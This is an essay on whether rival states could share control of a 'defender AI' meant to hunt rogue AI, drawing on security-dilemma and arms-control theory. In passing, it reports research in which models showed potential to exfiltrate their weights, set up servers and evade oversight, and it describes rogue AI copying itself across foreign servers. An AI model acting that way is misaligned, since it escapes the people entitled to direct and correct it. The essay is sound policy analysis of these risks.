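# Joint or International Control of Defender AI

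## What is a defender AI, and what would it mean to share control of it?

A defender AI is an AI system that its maker has built and authorised to detect, block or disable rogue AI, meaning AI systems that act outside the control of any person or institution entitled to direct them. Its owner, the state or firm that holds it, may want it only for protection. Other states or firms may still fear it, because a system that can track a rogue AI through a computer network could probably be used there for other purposes. One proposed remedy is joint control, under which several states or several firms hold the defender together and no member can use, change or withdraw it alone.

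Suppose state A builds a defender AI. A company loses control of an AI model, which copies itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries. A's defender breaks into the servers and shuts the copies down. Some of the servers are in state B, a rival of A. Officials in B are glad the rogue AI is gone, but they have also watched a foreign system enter machines on their soil and switch something off. Next time, it could switch off a missile-warning radar. A promises never to do this, but B has no assurance beyond the promise.

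A's defender AI is physically a very large file. A trained AI model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A rogue AI could therefore spread by copying its own weights from machine to machine. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, cites research in which models showed the potential to smuggle out their weights, set up cloud servers and evade oversight. It adds that a powerful rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten, in which case it would have to be stopped by force. But the defender can be copied too, and although B can count A's ships from a satellite, it has no comparable way to count copies of a model.

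At least one published study has examined such a tool as an option for the United States. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examined three measures with worldwide reach that Washington could in theory take alone and at short notice: nuclear detonations in space, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground; a shutdown of the internet; and specialised AI tools, including "hunter/killer AI". The AI tools would be more targeted than the other two, but Vermeer judged them speculative, doubted that they would work against a sophisticated opponent, and warned that people could lose control of the hunter as well.

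Vermeer calls an AI rogue when it operates outside human control and in ways that neither developers nor users intended. The definition based on entitlement is somewhat wider because it also covers a stolen model that thieves are running. The wider definition creates a problem for B, because somebody has to decide who is entitled to direct a given system, and B may worry that A will one day call a system run by B's own army rogue.

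### Why a defender looks like a weapon

The political scientist John Herz called B's predicament the "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Neighboring groups with no authority above them fear attack, so they gather power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats even if nobody wants a war.

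The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe (Jervis, 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). People can usually protect their homes without threatening their neighbors, for example by putting bars on the windows. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy also threatened any country with a coast to raid or trade to cut off, whatever the British intended.

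Jervis argued that the dilemma almost disappears where people can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. A purely defensive weapon keeps the enemy out of your territory and cannot enter the enemy's. Fortresses and systems that warn of an attack more or less fit that description, and so do some AI defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an agent that watches the logs and traffic of a single network and acts only on that network. When it sees signs of a break-in, it adds firewall rules, kills suspicious processes, changes credentials, isolates infected machines or sets up decoys. B has little reason to mind A owning such an agent, though perhaps some, because defenses can also protect an aggressor. Jervis remarked that criminals wear bulletproof vests as well as policemen, and in 1936 the German foreign minister expected new forts facing France to make the countries of Central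 Europe rethink their foreign policies.

A defender AI that operates only in its own country can't eliminate a rogue AI that has copies abroad. It has to enter the foreign machines that the rogue AI has seized, which takes much the same skill as breaking into any machine whose operator wants to keep it out. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues for teaching AI agents this skill because existing safeguards rest on assumptions about what attackers can do, and those assumptions weaken as AI agents become more capable and more widely available.

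Among the cases Jervis discussed, anti-submarine warfare is the closest parallel to a defender AI. In the 1970s some American officials were planning for a long war in Europe, in which the navy would have to hunt Soviet submarines that attacked shipping. Forces good at this might also find the missile submarines Moscow would use to retaliate after a nuclear strike. Because the two missions differ somewhat, Jervis thought it difficult but not impossible to design a force that could protect shipping without threatening the missile submarines. He also suggested that the United States might do better to forgo some protection against an unlikely threat if that would reassure the Russians. The two missions seem more alike for a defender AI, since both require it to find a machine, get in and stop a program, and they differ only in whose program it is.

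General-purpose models already have much of the skill needed to break into networks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with no human help and no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the stronger model succeeded 12 times out of 12, once in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50 of computing. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A government's real networks should be harder to break into, but B's planners would be careless to assume that a system built for that purpose would do worse than these general-purpose models.

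A's assurances would also meet with suspicion. Chan Ho-him's Associated Press report *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), carried by ABC News, describes relations between the two countries in September 2026, before a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The United States had accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems. China had accused the United States of holding Chinese companies down to build a monopoly. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had just published an essay arguing that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but also that Washington should slow China's progress and keep its chip restrictions. In response, the Chinese foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the remarks a Cold War playbook. Some people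 were more conciliatory, including Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, who spoke of a growing need for cooperation. But each government would still see the other's defender AI as part of this quarrel.

Montgomery (2006) found in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that states can reveal their motives through their choice of arms, without endangering themselves, only in the very narrow case where offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. A defender that crosses borders fails the first condition, so A has to reassure B of its good faith some other way, such as by sharing control of the defender.

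### Five forms of sharing

Sharing control can mean anything from something as small as a phone call, which requires A to give up almost nothing, to a merger that leaves A without a defender of its own. Each possible offer addresses a different part of B's fear.

The least demanding form of sharing is to share warnings. When state A's defender spots a rogue AI, A tells state B what it has seen and where. This helps reduce the risk that B finds an intruder in its networks and blames A. RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on an exercise in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attributing the attack correctly emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. With a warning line, B can ask A about an intruder it finds. But A still controls the defender, which can still enter B's networks. B also has to trust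 the warnings, which A could delay or invent, and some will be unsettling even when true. If A reports a rogue AI on a server deep inside B's defence ministry, B will want to know how A could see that server.

A could go further and offer the defender to B as a service. The weights would stay on A's computers, and B would call on the defender when it needed a network searched or cleaned, much as a company hires an outside security firm. B would have help against a rogue AI, but it may well fear A more. The agent in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, which was confined to its own network, had a full plan of that network, administrators' credentials and access to the monitoring tools. A's defender would work best with the same access, which B would have to give to a rival. B could limit the service to hospitals and banks, but that would leave its army without the defender's protection. A could also cut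 the service off, and would be most tempted to do so in a crisis between the two.

A could also share the technology, giving B its own copy of the defender or the knowledge to build one, with no common authority governing what either side does with it. Ronald Reagan's offer in the 1980s to share missile defence with the Soviet Union was of this kind. A copy would end B's dependence on A. B could run the defender on its own machines, take it apart in tests, and learn what A's version can do. But A would keep its version, so both sides would have a system able to enter the other's networks. Whether that is calmer than before depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence does, both can feel fairly safe. If attack does, and nobody can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one, Jervis expected arms races, and crises in which each side is tempted to strike first. The AI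 Security Institute's test doesn't show which of these situations a pair of defenders would create, because nobody was defending the network.

Having identical copies may not give A and B equal power, either. If A has ten times B's computing capacity, it can run roughly ten times as many instances of the same weights. A may also be keeping a newer version for itself, and B may suspect that the copy it received has a hidden flaw. A has worries too, because it can't take the weights back once B has them, and it now depends on B's security to keep them from being stolen.

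People who talk of "sharing" a defender often confuse technology sharing with joint control, which has the opposite effect. Technology sharing equalises power by increasing the number of parties that can act alone. If A has the only defender and gives B a copy, that number rises from one to two, and if A gives copies to ten states, it rises to eleven. Joint control restrains power, and if it works, no party can act alone. Jervis explained why rivals might accept such a bargain. Each would like the others to lose the power to cheat and would give up its own in return, but only if the others were under the same restraint.

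Giving each side a veto over use is the first form of sharing that restrains anyone. The defender may still sit in A's data centre, but it cannot start work until B agrees. If the lock holds, B need not fear that A will use this system against it. But A has the weights and could run a second copy elsewhere, or train a successor outside the agreement. A can promise to do neither, but the promise is hard to believe because A could later gain by breaking it, which is known as a commitment problem. A veto over use also falls short of full joint control, because A could still alter or withdraw the defender unless the veto covers those steps too. The veto also creates a new danger for A, because B can refuse consent while a rogue AI spreads, perhaps because it suspects a trick, or because the rogue AI came from one of B's own laboratories and B wants to avoid scrutiny. If a general-purpose model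 can get through a hardened test network in an afternoon, even an honest delay could do serious harm.

The last form is common ownership and command. The members run the system through a joint body that holds the weights, owns the computers and employs the operators. This body follows a threshold rule, acting only with the consent of at least *k* of its *n* members. With two members and *k* = 2, each has a veto. With ten members and *k* = 6, no state can act or block action alone, so B no longer fears that A will act by itself, but fears that A and five allies will outvote it. The Baruch Plan of 1946, the American proposal for an international authority over atomic energy, is the best-known attempt at something on this scale.

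Common ownership reduces B's fear more than any of the lesser offers, because A no longer has a defender of its own to misuse. But the computers have to be in some country, and that country's soldiers could seize them. A's engineers also built the first defender and could build another sooner than B's could, so B has to consider its fallback position, meaning how it would stand relative to A if the arrangement collapsed. That position would improve if B's engineers worked inside the joint body and learned how the system is made, but A would then be training the people best placed to build a defender for B.

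## Why would sharing calm a rival, and why might the rival not believe the offer?

The case for joint control is that state B would no longer have to work out what state A intends. If the defender AI can't run without B's consent, a hostile A can do no more with it than a friendly A, and B can plan on that basis. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, make a similar point about arms treaties. A side that can watch the other closely enough to catch any cheating at once doesn't need to trust the other side, whatever that side intends. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, applies the same reasoning to an AI safety pact, which could work without trust if each government were confident enough that the other was also constrained.

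A could gain from sharing too. A state can provoke a war just by growing stronger, because a neighbour may prefer to fight now than bargain later from weakness. In the model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), the rising state can therefore do better by giving away some of its new strength. European powers once did something like this when a state that had won territory let its rivals make compensating gains.

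In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller says he thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel much the same strategic desperation that led Japan to war in 1941. His possible remedies include joint development and technology exchanges. He adds that even a multinational group without China might reassure Chinese leaders if they expected America's allies to restrain the United States.

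### Reasons to doubt the offer

Suppose state A's foreign minister offers state B joint control of the defender. If such offers always reassured B, A would have reason to make one even if it planned to use the defender against B. B knows this, so it learns nothing from the offer. Fearon showed that when a state can announce anything it likes without penalty, its rival will generally make the same demands whatever it hears, and the risk of war does not change. A rival may discount even a true statement. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected bluster from St. Petersburg, and the warning barely changed their views.

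An offer is informative only if an insincere owner would lose more by making it than a sincere one would. A could spend $10 billion on a joint headquarters, but B would still learn little if the chance to misuse the defender was worth more than that to A. B would learn more from being given a working veto, because the veto would somewhat slow a sincere A's response to rogue AIs but would block an A that planned to use the defender against B. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. So A would probably do better to hand over the veto before asking for anything in return.

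Scholars disagree about how often states can find such a signal. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), offensive realists think states have to assume the worst about each other, while others think a well-meaning state should always be able to find a gesture that gives up enough to be believed without putting the state in too much danger. They found little empirical work on the question. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly, and that foreign audiences can almost always find words or actions that fit what they already suspect.

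The weaker side's offers also meet with suspicion. According to an essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, China wants arms control for AI partly because it intends to cheat while American law makes the United States comply, and partly because it is behind (NIPP, 2026). A reader persuaded by this would see the same motives in a Chinese offer of joint control.

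A might be sincere and still be unable to make B safe, because of the commitment problem. Fearon compares two states in this position to gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In repeated dealings, people can often keep a partner honest by retaliating after each betrayal, but that doesn't work here because the betrayed gunslinger would be dead.

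Fearon also worked out when an advantage in striking first makes every peaceful bargain unenforceable. Let *p*₁ be A's chance of winning a war if A attacks first, and *p*₂ its chance if B does. Let *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ be what the war would cost each side, as a share of whatever they are arguing over. No bargain can hold if

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ.

Suppose A wins 70 percent of the time if it attacks first and 40 percent if B does, and war costs each side a tenth of the stake. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 60 percent of the stake (70 minus 10). B, which wins 60 percent of the time when it attacks first, needs at least 50 percent. Together they need 110 percent, so no division of the stake can satisfy both. A defender that could blind B's radars in the opening minutes of a war would widen the gap between A's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if B does. Fearon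 doubted that leaders often face such a stark case, and thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other quarrels harder to settle.

B may also fear a bad peace more than an attack. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, in large part because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and this led to a war both sides would have liked to avoid. B would be in a similar position if joining meant freezing its programme or opening its networks, since either concession would weaken it in the next dispute.

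How much this should worry B depends on what A could do to it after breaking the promise. An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state nears superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem. But Fearon himself argues, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, that advanced AI is unlikely to let anyone disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, so even a large lead would give only limited power to coerce one. If he is right, a nuclear-armed B has less to fear than a state without nuclear weapons, because it could survive a betrayal and respond to it, and the prospect of a response might lead A to keep its promise.

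One proposal is to build the promise into the AI itself. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states design AI agents to carry out their instructions except where doing so would breach a chosen treaty. A defender designed this way might refuse an order to enter B's networks without B's consent. But B would have to verify that A was running that version, and A could train another one without the restriction.

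B also worries that the engineers, records and computers A keeps would put A ahead if the arrangement ended, even if A had never meant to cheat. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will not sign a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Such threats might get B to sign but would do little to calm it.

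A different essay in Lawfare points out that a model costs almost nothing to copy, so whoever is behind can catch up instantly if the leader shares it. I think this is true of the model but much less true of the ability to make the next one.

B could also ask for proof. Its inspectors would need access to every data centre big enough to run the defender before they could rule out a second copy. They would also have to read the defender's logs and study how it breaks into machines to check that A hasn't prepared it for use against B's radars. In the process, they would learn a good deal about A's networks and the software flaws A has found, all of which B could use in an attack.

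Coe and Vaynman built a model around this trade-off between openness and security. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Suppose B needs an 80 percent chance of catching a hidden copy, and A can't safely allow more than 60 percent. Then they can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with one. B needs a higher chance if A has more to gain from cheating, and A can safely allow less if more of its secrets are near what B inspects. Without the trade-off, a deal would always be possible in their model, however tempting it was to cheat.

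Their evidence includes Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Washington therefore never got the reassurance it wanted. Between the world wars, the most successful arms limits covered large warships, which the powers could count through espionage without letting inspectors in.

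A defender AI differs from a warship in this respect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are so widespread in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors of an AI system might learn a lot about a country's other weapons, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues more narrowly that the danger depends on whether work in a given area would advance dangerous capabilities, leak sensitive information or create openings for harm. A shared defender could easily do all three.

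Joint control eases the problem a little, because B has less need to inspect the shared system from outside if its own staff help run it. But B would still want to know whether A was keeping copies or successors elsewhere, and it could only find out by searching the rest of A's computers.

Finally, the government that makes the offer may not be the one that has to keep it. Fearon's commitment problem arises even if nobody's aims change, but aims do change. Mueller notes that both the United States and China will have new leaders in the foreseeable future, and that benign intentions can turn malignant. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that the two countries' work on climate shrank sharply when the first Trump administration withdrew its support. Contacts between AI policy researchers have lasted better because they never depended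 on top-level sponsorship. One example is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University that began in 2019. But think tanks can't put a state's defender under joint control; the state's leaders would have to agree to it, and so would their successors.

### An illustration: what B loses if the arrangement collapses

B can combine most of these doubts into a single probability, *p*, that the arrangement collapses, and weigh that risk against the outcome of refusing. In an invented example, B will trail A by 6 months if it refuses A's offer and continues developing its own defender. If it joins, it has to freeze its own programme. If the arrangement then collapses after a year, A will have moved 12 months further ahead and B will trail by 18. If the arrangement holds, the gap stops mattering, because neither side can use a defender alone.

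Joining therefore gives B an expected lag of 18*p* months, against a certain 6 if it refuses. On this measure alone, B should join only if *p* is below one third. Even a 10 percent chance of collapse each year adds up to 34 percent over four years, and by then the freeze would have delayed B by far more than 12 months.

Better terms for B change the answer a great deal:

| What B does inside the arrangement | B's lag after a collapse | B should join if the chance of collapse is |
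|---|---|---|
| Freezes its own programme | 18 months | below one third |
| Keeps a reduced programme | 9 months | below two thirds |
| Keeps its full programme | 6 months | anything short of certain |
| Holds a working copy of the defender, updated every 3 months | up to 3 months | anything at all |

These improvements have disadvantages for A. If B keeps its full programme, A has restricted itself and may soon face a second defender that B controls alone. If B holds a working copy, A has given up most of its lead, and B could search the copy for weaknesses in A's version. Giving B a copy is also closer to technology sharing than to joint control. Mueller describes the same tension in technology sharing, which may reduce a rival's suspicion but also tends to increase the rival's ability to attack.

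A does get something in return, because *p* isn't fixed. If B has frozen its programme, A can gain a year's lead by wrecking the arrangement. If B has kept pace, A gains much less, so it has less reason to do so. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) found a similar effect in a model where the leader in a technology race shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The laggard's threat to resume racing gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. This can work without perfect monitoring, and even where the leader couldn't credibly promise to pay the laggard to stay out. But when the rewards for coming first are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. An 18-month gap might be too large, since A would have little to fear from B's return to the race.

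Months of lag are also a narrow measure. A state with no other protection against rogue AIs might reasonably accept worse odds.

### Would restraint pay anyway?

Much of B's doubt comes from the belief that A would gain by breaking its word. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI (the most advanced systems) is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that governments can constrain how these systems are developed and deployed in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

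Other models of the rivalry reach different conclusions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Root's version, cooperation brings the most growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

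Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think the rivalry is closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate. Fearon thought that two states should have little trouble with a stag hunt, because they could talk. That is encouraging if Babic and Wong are right, but the two governments have been talking for years, which makes me doubt that a stag hunt fully describes their rivalry.

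If Martin and Kelly are right, their argument best addresses the worry that A could easily make an offer it didn't mean. A would have its own reasons for restraint, so B wouldn't need to take its word. The commitment problem would shrink too, but only if restraint was still in A's interest when its lead was greatest. Their argument is also about developing frontier AI, while B is at least as worried about how A will use a defender that already exists.

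Their answer on inspections is only partial. Audits may well show that A is complying, but B's auditors could still learn things that A needs to keep secret. Their argument also does little about A's head start. If both sides stop where they are, A stays ahead, and Salib expects Beijing to reject that kind of deal. Nor does the argument bind a later government, which may weigh its interests differently or not weigh them at all.

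## Who has proposed putting protective AI under shared control?

Since 2023, researchers and former officials have proposed several international bodies to protect the world from dangerous AI. Only two of the main proposals would share anything like a defender AI, and both would share it among friendly democracies. Under the others, countries would build advanced AI together or agree to stop building it. None would have rival states jointly control a single defender that no member can use alone, which state B would need to stop worrying about state A.

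### Defenders shared among friends

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has made the clearest case for a shared defender. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, he argued that regulation could never fully prevent rogue AIs, because some countries would have weak rules and some criminals would ignore strong ones. He said humanity therefore needed a "Plan B" of building defensive AI systems more intelligent than the rogue ones.

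Bengio proposed that nonprofit laboratories in several democracies develop protective AI. Governments would fund most of the work, but the laboratories would be independent of them and have no other mission. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool some of their computing power.

Bengio wanted several laboratories partly so that if one of the democracies collapsed, or one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, the others would have systems about as strong to counter it. This makes the network closer to technology sharing than to joint control, since only its rules would stop a laboratory from acting alone. He also left open who would decide to deploy a defender. The laboratories would work with the members' national security agencies to deploy their systems, so in practice the agencies might well be in command. He gave the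 network no explicit power over other countries' AI projects.

Bengio considered how outsiders would see this arrangement. The rules would forbid the laboratories to use AI for military or economic dominance, and the laboratories would probably share some of their safety methods with every country, including dictatorships. But they would keep secret any advances they made in AI, as well as their defensive methods, so that a rogue AI couldn't learn to get around those defences. A country outside the group would therefore see its rivals secretly building AI meant to surpass anything published, and promising not to misuse it. It couldn't check the promise, because the defences would be hidden from it too.

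Bengio's idea of a coalition has survived, but its likely membership has changed, because the United States is now one of the powers to guard against. The Logic's *Bengio says Canada can't go it alone* reports his warning that Canada must join with like-minded democracies or face domination by the United States, China and their technology companies. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a 2026 discussion of a similar coalition, which Canadian prime minister Mark Carney had encouraged in a speech at Davos. One policy adviser said that little had followed from the speech, and that Canada didn't have the chips to make anyone listen if it called for a pause. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), however, Bengio argued for managing the most powerful AI as a public good for the whole world.

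Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) proposed a more official coalition in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, an American think tank. The coalition would start with the AI safety institutes that the American and British governments had set up, and add other allies case by case. Members would prepare for hostile states and criminals using the best AI, and for an AI that had escaped its makers' control. They would share tests of these threats and work together on countermeasures, which would probably use advanced AI themselves.

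Zelikow and colleagues say the coalition might have to build AI models designed to do terrible harm, to learn how to stop such models and recognise when somebody else is making one. They compare this to vaccine research, in which scientists have to handle dangerous germs and sometimes create them. This comes fairly close to sharing a defender, although the essay is more about designing countermeasures than running them. The core coalition would not regulate anyone, and each government would keep its own authority. A wider group of countries that supply chips and cloud computing might use export controls to enforce safety terms, but Zelikow and colleagues take no position on that.

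China would be outside the core but welcome in the suppliers' group and in the international panel of scientists, chaired by Bengio, that reports on AI safety. Chinese officials would have people to talk to in these wider groups, but wouldn't see what the core was building. The essay openly says the project should centre on "securing democratic advantage". B would find it hard to tell a laboratory that makes harmful AI for defensive research from one that makes it for use.

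The essay expected its agenda to take shape in 2025. The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, now runs demanding tests of threats, including the simulated break-ins by two OpenAI models. But testing threats is the easier half of the plan, and it doesn't require the allies to agree on who may use a countermeasure. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and one of the essay's four authors, later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which relies on rivals' ability to sabotage one another's AI projects.

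### Building the AI together

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making a single laboratory the only place in the world where advanced AI could lawfully be developed. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Member states would ban all other training runs above a computing limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ operations. Cloud companies would refuse jobs over the limit, and member states would check on one another. Members would also stop selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

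Under the plan proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues, any state could join, and the United States and China might lead the effort. Members would share the scientific discoveries and later the profits, but few people would have access to the research, which would take place at a heavily guarded site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues did not specify voting rules, and they set aside the question of whether governments would agree to the plan.

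Members of MAGIC would develop AI together rather than share a defender. MAGIC's sensitive systems would have no connection to the internet, so they couldn't pursue a rogue AI on foreign servers. It would instead protect against rogue AI by making it less likely to exist. B would be reassured mainly by being a member and by knowing that A was no longer allowed a rival project.

Miotti (2025) expanded the plan in *Taking control*, a paper first written for the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. In this version, the consortium would also prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally, using sanctions and other diplomatic pressure against countries that refused to join. It would also maintain a "kill switch", which is a procedure for officials and not an AI. The officials would watch for danger, raise the alarm, and then have the developer or the cloud company stop a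 training run or withdraw a model. They would hold drills, for example by getting OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The procedure works as long as a company still controls the model and responds to the officials. It would do little about a rogue AI that had already copied itself onto hidden servers, which is when a defender AI would be needed.

Miotti hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within 12 months of the summit. Instead, at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, ten countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed to form a network of safety institutes, and 16 companies promised to publish how they assess risks. Leading companies have since trained models far above the proposed limit. *A Narrow Path*, a later plan from Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, begins with measures that individual countries can take immediately, intended to prevent anyone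 from building superintelligence for 20 years, and adds international institutions in its second phase.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, proposed merging a leading American AI company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory that might be called OpenSeek. If both governments put their AI money into OpenSeek, and it stayed ahead of every other laboratory, each government would know that it had the best model. If the United States instead only promised to give China its best model, China would suspect it of keeping a better one secret.

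OpenSeek would train one base model and turn it into an American and a Chinese version, each adjusted to its country's politics and values. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models about equally, so that neither could run far more copies than the other. The laboratory would have no authority over outside projects, so it would have to outdo them.

Goldstein and Salib proposed sharing development, but each government would command its own version of the result. If OpenSeek built a defender, A and B would each get one and could each send it into the other's networks. The plan protects B's fallback position, because if the laboratory closed, both countries would have the same model and engineers who had learned much the same things. It is weaker against secret projects. Engineers from either country could take what they learned at OpenSeek to a hidden laboratory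 at home, and then neither side could be sure that OpenSeek was still the best in the world.

The two governments have not taken up the idea, and by 2026 Salib was writing about a different deal, one on the pace of AI.

### With or without the rival

A coalition can restrain its strongest member, A. Karl Mueller relied on this when he suggested that a group without China might still reassure Chinese leaders. But a coalition also gives A access to its allies' scientists, chips and money. A's rival, B, has to guess whether those allies would refuse A anything in a crisis, when they might depend on A's soldiers for their own safety. If B guesses that they wouldn't, it will see A as stronger and no more restrained, and will fear it more than before.

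Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes in unusual detail how far allies could restrain the United States. It bases the project on Intelsat, the international consortium set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. Each founder's leaders could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before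 anyone could combine the parts.

This is a fairly strong form of joint control. It applies to a project to build AGI, but the same lock could be used on a defender. The problem for B is who would hold the keys, since the plan leaves China out of the founding group on the assumption that Washington would not accept it. China could join later, but later members could buy at most 23 percent of the shares in total. Even if China bought them all, it would have less than the third of the votes needed to block a major decision, and it would hold no part of the weights.

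Countries that did not join the project but stopped training the most advanced models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a small share of the equity, and a commitment that the members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. That commitment directly addresses B's fear. But to receive it, B would have to stop training its own most advanced models, and would then be in a poor position to respond if the members broke their word. The proposal's author expects many of the details to be wrong and does not currently plan to develop them further.

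Other plans include the rival from the start. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. They would be the first members of its governing council, and each would check compliance through its own intelligence gathering as well as through the agreement. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports a 2024 statement in which Western and Chinese scientists called for international preparations for AI emergencies. Neither plan would create a shared defender. Proposals that include the rival more fully tend to put less under shared control, presumably to be realistic.

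| Proposal | Would China have a seat? | What members would share | Who would command it | Power over outside AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | No | Research on defensive AI | Independent laboratories, with members' security agencies | None stated |
| Zelikow and colleagues | Only in the wider circles | Threat tests and countermeasures | Member governments | None for the core group |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Yes | Development of advanced AI | The consortium, with no voting rules given | A ban on large training runs, and chip controls |
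| Miotti | Yes | Development and an emergency shutdown procedure | The consortium and national regulators | The same, plus sanctions |
| Goldstein and Salib | Yes, as one of two members | A base model and computing power | Each country, for its own version | None |
| Forethought | Only as a later member | Development of AGI | Weighted votes, 52 percent American | Exclusion from AI trade |

Friendly countries could start alone and admit rivals later. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a council, a monitoring agency and a joint research laboratory, which a core group could set up first and which should eventually cover every country. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, cite the Financial Action Task Force as a precedent for such growth. It began with the G7 countries and now has 40 members. But banks outside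 that group had little reason to fear that it would attack them while they waited to join. With a defender, the years before B joins may be the most dangerous.

### Would a major power give up its own?

All these plans require the leading states to give something up, and history is discouraging. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms treaties going back to 1868 and found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute.

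Some treaties look like exceptions. The major powers banned biological weapons in 1972, but they had nuclear weapons, and British analysts thought germs would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a megaton bomb. The treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union broke it. The superpowers agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in space, after largely losing interest in doing so. They limited missile defences in 1972, when such defences barely worked, and the United States withdrew from that treaty once the defences began to look practical.

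It's less clear that this record rules out joint control of a defender. The shared system would still protect A from rogue AIs, but A would have no substitute for a defender it could turn on B. B most wants A to give up that use, and A's generals may be reluctant to do so for the reasons Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. They add that the world has no precedent for an intelligent technology either, so governments may accept arrangements they have always refused.

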